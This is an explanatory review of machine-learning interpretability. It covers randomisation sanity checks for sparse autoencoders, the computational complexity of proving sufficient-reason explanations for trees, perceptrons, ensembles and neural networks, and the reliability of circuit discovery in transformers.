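Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, such as legal terminology. They often call the latents "features" too, although latents are part of the network's internal activity, not its input.

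An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model read passages in which each latent is active and write a short description of it. A language model then uses this description to predict where else the latent will be active, and the latent's auto-interpretability score measures how good these predictions are.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE got similar automated interpretability scores, especially on the larger models. The scores fell to around chance in a control where every occurrence of a token entered the network as a new random vector.

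The control suggests that readable latents can come from structure already present in the input. Even in a random transformer, the word "contract" enters as the same vector each time. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If x = Dz plus noise, where z has few non-zero entries, then Wx = (WD)z plus noise, with the same z. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on "contract", and the description "the word 'contract'" will predict its activity well. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the auto-interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from a trained model, though they don't claim that SAEs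 learn nothing from one.

Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart in some other settings. Heap and colleagues cite one earlier study in which auto-interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and another in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer was trained. They suggest that language differs from chess because some words, such as "serendipitous", are rare, while useful chess concepts need not be.

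Auto-interpretability is only one way to judge an SAE. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. They found that gains on the usual measures, such as reconstructing activations accurately from few active latents, don't reliably lead to better results in practical use. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts.

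### Randomising the explanation tool instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They froze the SAE's directions (the columns of W₂) at random values in one baseline, and did the same to W₁, which largely determines when each latent is active, in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

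The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot, because a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point. The stricter versions did noticeably worse on some measures. On editing, SAEs with fully frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. In one comparison of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79% and the two stricter ones about 60%. Even the stricter versions trained everything they hadn't frozen, so the experiment shows that these scores can be high with little learning of directions, but not that fully random SAEs do as well as trained ones.

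Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well from mostly wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

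Other work has found measures on which training does make a clear difference:

- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a well-studied circuit, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence.
- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high auto-interpretability scores on a random network, this time GPT-2. But the latents did not recur when the SAE was trained again from a different random start, so the paper proposes recurrence as an additional check.
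- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for concepts in the individual dimensions of a model's activations. On untrained copies of two models, none of 175 concepts passed its threshold, and on a third model 11 did. It used only one random seed per model.
- *SAE-Audit* (2026) studied descriptions of clinical trials. SAE latents detected 58 expert-labelled attributes, against 19 for an untrained random dictionary of the same size and 5 for the model's own neurons.

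Even in the clinical study, the result depended on the measure. A probe built on the SAE predicted whether a trial would be completed at least as accurately as one built on the random dictionary, but *SAE-Audit* doesn't claim that the SAE was clearly better at this. A random dictionary may be good enough for prediction even if people can't interpret its entries.

### What a pass rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for chance. The paper recommends treating a randomised network as a null hypothesis, the assumption that an experiment tries to reject. For example, one could apply the explanation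 method to the trained network and to 20 randomised copies. If the trained network had learned nothing, it would have the highest of the 21 scores with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a top score is modest evidence of learning.

But the paper calls this "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well and all beat the random copies.

A method that is supposed to tell people what a model has learned must pass the randomisation test, because it must give different explanations for models that have learned different things. An explanation can be true even if it stays the same when the model is randomised. For example, the full set of features is a sufficient reason for every prediction of every model, so it is useless as an explanation.

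A worthless method can also pass the weight test easily. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and draw the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would do better on the test than the gradient does.

Passing the randomisation test does not show that any particular explanation is correct, even for a sensible method. Suppose a method names the feature with the highest exact SHAP score. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), it names income. If the bank changed its rule to x2 AND (x1 OR x3), the method would name collateral, so it responds correctly to the change. But "income suffices" is false under the original rule, because the bank declines (1,0,0). Proving or refuting that claim requires checking the bank's actual model on inputs that keep this applicant's income and vary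 the other features.

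## How hard is it to compute a guaranteed explanation?

How hard it is to prove an explanation correct depends on the kind of model and on the claim being proved. Researchers have classified the difficulty for many combinations of the two.

Some researchers wanted explanations with proofs because the popular heuristic methods had none. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call provable guarantees crucial in safety-critical systems, and anyone who promises such guarantees needs to know which ones can be computed. Barceló and colleagues instead wanted to test the folklore that some models are more interpretable than others, such as linear models compared with deep neural networks. People repeated this without defining interpretability precisely enough to prove or refute it. Barceló and colleagues proposed asking the same question about each kind of model and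 comparing how much computation the answers take.

### Four questions about three kinds of model

Their example is a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, that the system rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal. These answers correspond to three of the four queries below. The remaining query checks whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

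- **Minimum change required:** can changing at most k features of this instance change the prediction?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** does this instance have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Check sufficient reason:** is this particular set of features a sufficient reason?
- **Count completions:** if these features keep their values, how many completions get output 1?

All the models take yes/no features and give a yes/no output. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up the weights of the features that are present and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network, here with ReLU units.

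| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model "strictly more c-interpretable" than another for a given query if, under the usual complexity assumptions, the query belongs to a strictly lower complexity class for the first than for the second. Decision diagrams are strictly more c-interpretable than neural networks on all four queries, and perceptrons are on all but counting. This supports the folklore that both are more interpretable than neural networks. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are more c-interpretable than the other on every query,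 because smallest reasons are easier to find for perceptrons and completions are easier to count for diagrams.

### Where the entries come from

A decision tree for the loan rule might test income first, then collateral, and then, if there is no collateral, a guarantor. To check whether income and a guarantor suffice for applicant (1,1,1), we can delete the branches for "no income" and "no guarantor". Every leaf still reachable is an approval, so the two features suffice. This check takes one pass through the tree, regardless of the number of completions.

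One pass also finds the minimum change. Starting from the leaves, the algorithm computes for each test how many features must change to reach a refusal from there. For (1,1,1), this number is one at the guarantor test and two at the collateral test, where both the collateral and the guarantor must be removed. It is one at the income test, because removing the income leads straight to a refusal.

A smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because there are so many candidates. A tree with 50 features has about 10 billion sets of ten features, and although each set is quick to check, no known method avoids searching through something like all of them in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating a known hard problem into it. That problem is to choose the fewest points in a network of arrows so that every other point has an arrow from a chosen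 one. Finding a subset-minimal reason for a tree avoids this difficulty, because dropping features one at a time needs only one quick check per feature.

For perceptrons, a greedy algorithm finds a smallest reason. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 5 points for income, 3 for collateral and 2 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. One applicant has income, collateral, a guarantor and no missed payment, so she scores 10. If none of her features were fixed, the worst case would be a missed payment and nothing else, which scores −4. Fixing income raises this worst-case score by 5, fixing the clean payment record raises it by 4, fixing collateral by 3, and fixing the guarantor by 2.

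These amounts stay the same whichever other features are fixed, so the algorithm can fix the feature with the largest amount first. Income raises the worst case to 1, which is not enough, and the payment record then raises it to 5. Income and a clean record therefore guarantee the loan, and no single feature would. The same ranking gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Without income she would still have 5 points and get the loan, but with a missed payment as well she would have 1, which is too few.

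In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. A network can imitate any logical formula. With 0 for false and 1 for true, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT x, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes x1 AND x2, and these two can be combined to give OR. Questions that are hard for formulas are therefore hard for networks. For example, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the network gives every input the same output. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also give a fast way to check whether a formula is true under every assignment, which is the standard coNP-complete problem.

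Finding a network's smallest sufficient reason combines this check with the search through sets, which is why the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. To prove that it is among the hardest problems there, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about formulas such as

x3 OR (x1 AND x2).

The question is whether at most k of the conditions in the last bracket are enough to make the whole formula true. With k = 1 the answer is no, since neither x1 nor x2 is enough alone. But if we simply turn the formula into a network and ask about the instance (1,1,1), we get a yes, because x3 alone is a sufficient reason. The proof has to stop features outside the bracket from helping. It does this by making k + 1 copies of each of them and requiring the formula to hold for every copy:

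(x3a OR (x1 AND x2)) AND (x3b OR (x1 AND x2)).

Fixing x3a now leaves the second half undecided. In general, if a reason has at most k features, at least one copy of the formula has no fixed variables from outside the bracket. The network therefore has a sufficient reason of size k exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

The most surprising entry is probably counting for perceptrons. Suppose a hiker has items weighing 5, 3 and 2 kg and a rucksack that holds 5 kg. A perceptron with these weights and a threshold of 6 outputs 1 for exactly the selections that are too heavy. Three of the eight selections are too heavy, so the other five fit. Counting a perceptron's completions is therefore at least as hard as counting the selections that fit in a rucksack, which is #P-complete.

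This problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. If each of 50 features is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10, a program can build a table of how many combinations reach each total from 0 to 500, adding one feature at a time. With 30-digit weights, the table would be impossibly long. Exact counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and neural networks, but Barceló and colleagues also show that, for any perceptron, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the right count. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for neural networks, because even a rough estimate would show whether a formula has any satisfying assignments, which would solve SAT.

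### Shallow and deep networks

The classes used so far can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs work with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues turned to parameterized complexity, which measures running time in terms of both the input size and a second quantity, k.

Two NP-complete problems show why this matters. One asks for k street corners such that every street has a chosen corner on at least one end. The other asks for k people who all know one another. An algorithm can solve the first in about 2^k × n steps for an input of size n, so with k = 10 and n = 1,000,000 it needs about a billion steps, which a computer can easily do. Computer scientists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. They believe no comparable algorithm exists for the second problem, and trying every group of ten among a million people would take about 10^53 steps. Above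 the fixed-parameter tractable problems, there is a hierarchy of increasingly difficult levels.

In the minimum change required query, k is the number of features one may change. Barceló and colleagues measured the query's difficulty with a hierarchy built from circuits of majority gates, in which level t corresponds to circuits of depth t. For networks with 3t + 3 layers whose weights don't have too many digits, the query is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. It therefore belongs to level 10 for six-layer networks (t = 1) and is hard for level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If these levels differ, which nobody has proved, the query is easier for six layers than for 36.

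This supports the folklore less strongly than the first table does. It concerns one query, it can't be used to compare six layers with 12, and the six-layer problem is already hard for the first level of the hierarchy.

### Is an easy model an interpretable one?

Barceló and colleagues define interpretability by how much work a computer must do, whereas most definitions refer to what people understand. They don't claim that theirs is the right definition. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) also separates computational interpretability from human understanding. For example, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 weights almost instantly, but if that reason has 3,000 features, nobody will learn much from it.

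Another problem is that "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the model. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if an odd number of 50 features are present. Changing any feature changes the output, so every path of a decision tree for this rule must test all 50 features, and the tree has 2^50 leaves. A small neural network can compute the same rule. The queries count as easy for the tree because they take time polynomial in its size, even though the tree would not fit on an ordinary computer. The table therefore compares models of similar size, which may be able to express very different functions.

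The ranking also depends on the queries, as the tie between diagrams and perceptrons shows. Barceló and colleagues wanted a more general approach that doesn't depend on particular queries. *ExplAIner* (2026) takes a step in that direction with a logical language in which users can write their own queries. For suitable kinds of models, checking a proposed answer is tractable. But under standard assumptions, finding one can require more than a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver, even when the model is a decision tree.

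### Reasons that hold with high probability

Strict sufficient reasons are often long, so many users would settle for a set of features with a precision of at least 0.95. In the worst case, finding such a set takes more computation than finding a strict sufficient reason, even though the requirement is weaker.

Wäldchen and colleagues studied whether an instance has a set of at most k features whose precision reaches a threshold δ. They proved that deciding this is complete for the class NP^PP for Boolean circuits when all completions are equally likely. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP, the class of questions about whether a count reaches a threshold, so an algorithm may guess the set and have the oracle check its precision in a single step. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives the result for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, and notes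 that researchers assume this class to be significantly harder than either NP or PP. A single counterexample refutes a set only when δ = 1, so at these lower thresholds the counterexamples have to be counted.

Sampling can replace counting if the threshold doesn't have to be sharp. Wäldchen and colleagues define a version of the problem that only requires distinguishing sets with precision at least δ from those with precision at most δ − γ. This replaces the counting oracle with BPP, the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Finding a small set is still hard, though. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this version can always get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest set, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500,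 while an algorithm that always returned all 1,000 features would be within a factor of 1,000.

Guaranteed explanations are easier to compute for decision trees, but often still hard. A set's precision is easy to compute for a tree because the completions are easy to count. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) used this to show that the question drops from NP^PP to NP for trees, and conjectured that it is still NP-hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proved that finding a smallest set is hard for every fixed δ above 0, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) showed that even approximating its size is hard. More surprisingly, the 2022 paper also proved that even a subset-minimal set is hard to find for trees when δ is below 1, although a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds one when δ = 1.

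The simple algorithm drops features one at a time. It can fail because fixing more features sometimes lowers the precision. For the loan applicant (1,0,1), fixing x2 = 0 lowers the precision from 3/8 to 1/4.

The loan rule avoids this difficulty because it is monotone, so gaining a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. For an approved applicant, we can therefore drop all the missing features first without lowering the precision. After that, dropping more features never raises it, so the simple algorithm works again. The 2022 paper proves that subset-minimal sets are easy to find for monotone trees in general. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding both subset-minimal and smallest sets when each part of the tree shares few features with the rest.

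A model that isn't monotone can defeat the algorithm. Suppose that a job and a pension are each as likely as not, independently, and that a model approves applicants at these rates, depending on the other features:

| | Pension | No pension |
|---|---|---|
| **Job** | 75% | 50% |
| **No job** | 50% | 100% |

For an approved applicant with both a job and a pension, fixing both features gives a precision of 0.75, fixing either one alone gives 0.625, and fixing neither gives 0.6875. If the threshold is 0.65, an algorithm that drops features one at a time would stop at the pair, because dropping either feature takes the precision below the threshold. But dropping both would keep it above. The number of groups of features that might be dropped together grows exponentially with the number of features.

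### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Bassan and colleagues found that, for perceptrons, explaining one decision with sufficient reasons is easier than explaining the whole model, but this intuitive result does not hold for decision diagrams or neural networks. Each cell below gives the complexity for one instance and then for all inputs. A necessary feature appears in every sufficient reason, and an irrelevant feature appears in no subset-minimal sufficient reason. Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for questions of the form "for every ... there exists ...".

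| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial → polynomial | Polynomial → coNP-complete | coNP-complete → coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete → polynomial | Polynomial → coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete → coNP-complete |
| Is a feature irrelevant? | coNP-complete → polynomial | coNP-complete → coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete → coNP-complete |
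| Is a feature necessary? | Polynomial → polynomial | Polynomial → polynomial | Polynomial → coNP-complete |

Counting completions is equally hard for one instance and for all inputs.

The reversal comes from the number of candidates. Suppose a model approves anyone who has at least ten of 20 features. For an applicant with all 20, any ten form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 of them. A global sufficient reason has to suffice for every input, and Bassan and colleagues prove that only one is subset-minimal. It contains exactly the features that can each change the decision on their own for at least one input. An algorithm can therefore check the features one by one, which takes polynomial time for a tree and one solver call per feature for a neural network.

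For a perceptron, deciding whether a feature can ever affect the output can be hard. If all weights are whole numbers and the feature is worth one point, it matters only if some combination of the other features adds up to exactly one point less than the threshold. Deciding whether some numbers from a list add up to a given total is an NP-complete problem. The greedy algorithm avoids this problem because it explains the decision for a single applicant, whose feature values are all known.

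A global reason may be easy to compute but of little use. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues point out that the strict definition lets us omit only features that never matter, so a global reason often contains almost every feature. The version that averages precision over inputs is more flexible, and they give polynomial-time algorithms for it.

### Combining simple models

Explanations are easy to check for a single decision tree but not for a random forest. Bassan and colleagues show that combining trees or linear models by a vote makes Barceló's four queries as hard as they are for a neural network. Combining neural networks does not change the complexity class, because one larger network can compute the same output.

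Making the trees smaller doesn't help in the worst case. The forest that encodes a SAT problem needs only one tiny tree per clause, so its difficulty comes from the vote. Using fewer trees does help, because all inputs that reach the same combination of leaves, one per tree, get the same output. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, which a program can go through, but fifty such trees have up to 10^100. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most m^k combinations, which is polynomial in m for any fixed k. Finding a smallest reason remains NP-hard even for one tree, but with a fixed number of trees it is still easier than for a network.

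With linear models, by contrast, two are enough to make checking a sufficient reason hard. Suppose one model votes yes if the applicant's points total at least T, and the other votes yes if they total at most T. If approval requires both votes, the ensemble approves only applicants with exactly T points, and checking whether any exist is the same adding-up problem as before. With five linear models, finding a smallest sufficient reason already has the full difficulty of Σ₂ᵖ. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who care about computing explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

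Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, keep some of the perceptron's advantages. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues use a similar greedy algorithm to find a smallest sufficient reason. Because one feature's contribution doesn't depend on the others, the algorithm needs only the highest and lowest value of each function. If each feature takes only a few values, a program can find these by trying them all, even when the functions are neural networks. If a feature can be any number in a range, finding the lowest output of a neural network or of boosted trees becomes hard, and checking a sufficient reason is then coNP-complete. For splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, calculus still finds the highest and lowest values quickly.

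Bassan and colleagues found no such dependence on the type of input for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks. For additive models, they suggest dividing numerical features into intervals, as many people who build these models already do. This is fine if the features are divided before training. If a bank trained its model on exact incomes and someone introduced income brackets only for the proof, the proof would be about a different model.

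### Do these results justify heuristics?

The hardness theorems partly support the claim that heuristics are the best anyone can do. Suppose a polynomial-time method always returned a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a neural network's output. It would return the empty set exactly when the output never changes, and deciding this is coNP-complete. So unless P = NP, any polynomial-time method for neural networks, whether Anchors or one not yet invented, must sometimes return an insufficient reason, include unnecessary features, or return nothing.

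The theorems don't establish how often a method fails, and they would hold even if it failed on only one network in a trillion. The hard networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles and may look nothing like a bank's trained model. Barceló and colleagues would like an analysis of what makes models hard to interpret in practice. Only tests such as the audits of LIME and Anchors can show how often a method fails on trained models.

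Marques-Silva goes further and argues that such problems may be intractable in theory but hardly ever are in practice. His strongest evidence comes from random forests. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) computed subset-minimal sufficient reasons for forests trained on 32 datasets and compared the running times with those of Anchors. For one dataset with nine features, the forest had 8,288 nodes, and each explanation required nine solver calls, one per feature. An explanation took about 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 for Anchors. Nine features is a very small problem, but Marques-Silva reports more generally that guaranteed explanations for random forests were faster to compute than heuristic ones. The hardness theorems therefore don't justify using a heuristic for forests like these.

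"Hardly ever" is too strong a claim to make about all models. Marques-Silva acknowledges that scaling to complex models is difficult, and a solver that is fast on 32 forests may take years on a large neural network.

Some errors of heuristic methods are not caused by computational complexity. Anchors often includes unnecessary features even for decision trees, whose subset-minimal reasons are easy to compute, because it uses only the model's outputs. A bank with a decision tree or a points system could keep using Anchors and check, in one pass over the model, whether each rule guarantees the model's decision before sending the rule to an applicant.

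## How reliable is circuit discovery, and what can be proved about circuits?

A sufficient reason identifies input features that settle a decision, but not how the network gets from those features to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these steps. They look for a circuit, a part of the network's computation graph that they believe produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a plausible date. Most methods for finding circuits are heuristic, so a circuit is open to the same doubts as a list of features from LIME or Anchors. It may not be enough to produce the behaviour, may contain parts that do nothing, and may match the network only on the inputs tested.

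### Running part of a network

In a computation graph, the nodes are operations and the edges carry the result of one operation to the next. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons. A circuit keeps only some of the edges, but its nodes still need a value for each missing edge, so it can't run by itself.

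Researchers supply these values by patching. Zero ablation sets every edge outside the circuit to zero, and mean ablation sets each one to its average value. A third option takes the values from an altered input. For example, a model given "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues describe changing 1973 to 1901, running the model and storing all its internal values. They then run the model on the original sentence, using the stored values on every edge outside the circuit. If the output still favours numbers above 73, the circuit's edges must be carrying the information about the first date.

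Whether a circuit looks right can depend on the values that replace the units outside it. Suppose a network computes the loan rule with two hidden units. Unit a is 1 if the applicant has an income, and unit b is 1 if there is collateral or a guarantor. The output is ReLU(a + b − 1), and the bank approves at 0.5 or more. The proposed circuit is unit a alone. Zero ablation sets b to 0, so the circuit refuses everyone and agrees with the network on five of the eight possible applicants. Mean ablation sets b to its mean, 3/4, so the circuit approves everyone with an income and agrees on seven.

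Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of sensitivity in real transformer circuits. Seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation greatly changed the faithfulness scores, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's performance. They conclude that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices, since the ablation determines what task the circuit must perform. In the loan network, zero ablation tests whether income is enough for applicants with no security, and mean ablation tests whether it is enough for applicants with average security. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with the ablation used, just as a precision figure needs to be reported with its distribution.

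*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) automated the search. The procedure starts with the whole graph and works back from the output, removing one component at a time. A component stays out if removing it changes the model's behaviour by less than a chosen threshold, and otherwise it goes back in. Removing input features one at a time in this way finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason, but removing network components has less predictable effects, and the resulting circuit depends on the order of removal and on the threshold.

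### Tests on six published circuits

Shi and colleagues ran three tests on each of six circuits from earlier papers. Other researchers had also used these circuits as benchmarks for automated methods. Two were synthetic, meaning that someone had built them into the model and knew the right answer. The other four came from trained transformers.

- **Equivalence.** Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score on one example. The circuit and the model should beat each other equally often, so the test looks for evidence against |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
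- **Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should be useless for the task once the circuit is knocked out. The test checks whether the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter. To judge how much change is enough, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed to be irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing an edge from those.

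| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing documentation in code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object of a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the dates above) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, so none passed all three tests. Removing 20% of the edges from two of these circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so both were clearly larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues add that the circuits were still far from random subnetworks.

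The equivalence results are the hardest to interpret, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored a negligible 0.001 below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the sentences and far below it on the other half would pass. So these four failures don't establish that the circuits were badly wrong. The independence failures are more informative, because they mean that the rest of the model still held information about the task. A pass on any of the tests means only that the data contained no strong evidence against the circuit.

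A circuit can also do well on the data used to test it and fail elsewhere. In the loan network, unit a with mean ablation is wrong only about an applicant who has an income and nothing else. If the bank's records contain no such applicant, the circuit matches the network on every record. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) cites work by Friedman and colleagues (2024) on such "interpretability illusions". In these, a simplified version of a model imitates it on one dataset but behaves differently outside the original distribution.

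### Eighty-five circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that matches the network on every relevant input may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

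They first ran every possible circuit on its own, without the other neurons and edges, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of the 85 by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron consistently with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

Other researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", or as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". These algorithms have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could correspond to each step, and tested them by changing the step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there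 were 159 perfect ways to map one or the other onto the network. The researchers had tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list.

Some of the 85 circuits may just be others with unneeded connections added, because circuits in this count didn't have to be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not single one out. The two algorithms are also incompatible accounts of what the network does between input and output. A perfect score on this test would support the claim that the network's first layer computes "not both", and also the claim that it computes "the first but not the second".

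The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. This might mean that models trained on many tasks have fewer competing explanations.

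Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can continue any valid circuit in the earlier layers. They point out that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the output, because any explanation that lets them do so will serve.

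### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary neural networks of the previous section. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons with all the connections among them, and its size as the number of neurons. A circuit C is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network M. The local question concerns a known input x, and the global one concerns every input:

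local: ∃C with at most k neurons: C(x) = M(x)

global: ∃C with at most k neurons, ∀x: C(x) = M(x).

The local question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on x. To prove that it is NP-complete, Adolfi and colleagues start from the problem of finding k people who all know one another. For k = 3, they build a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are, and the network outputs 1 if at least three pair neurons are active. The full network therefore outputs 1 if there are at least three pairs of acquaintances.

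Suppose we want a circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs 1. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and neurons for at least three pairs, so it can include neurons for at most three people. Three people form three pairs only if they all know one another, so the circuit exists exactly when such a group does.

This network has four layers however many people there are, so a fast method for shallow networks would also solve the original problem. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help much either. Ten mutual acquaintances correspond to a circuit of 57 neurons, and researchers believe, for the reasons given in the previous section, that no fixed-parameter algorithm can find such a group. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard in this sense even when the depth, the weights, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the circuit size are all small.

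The global question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof uses a network containing a list of alternatives that together cover every case, so the network always outputs 1. For example, if the alternatives are "has a job", "has a pension" and "has no job", the smallest circuit needs only the two about jobs. Finding the smallest circuit means choosing the fewest alternatives that still cover every case, and checking a choice means considering every input.

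| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can the network lose any k neurons of a given group without a change in output? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
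| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit (defined below) | Polynomial | Open |

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method always finds a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can be made to come within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. Allowing randomised methods that are right with high probability doesn't help. The result about percentages doesn't rule out a method that is always within, say, a factor of two.

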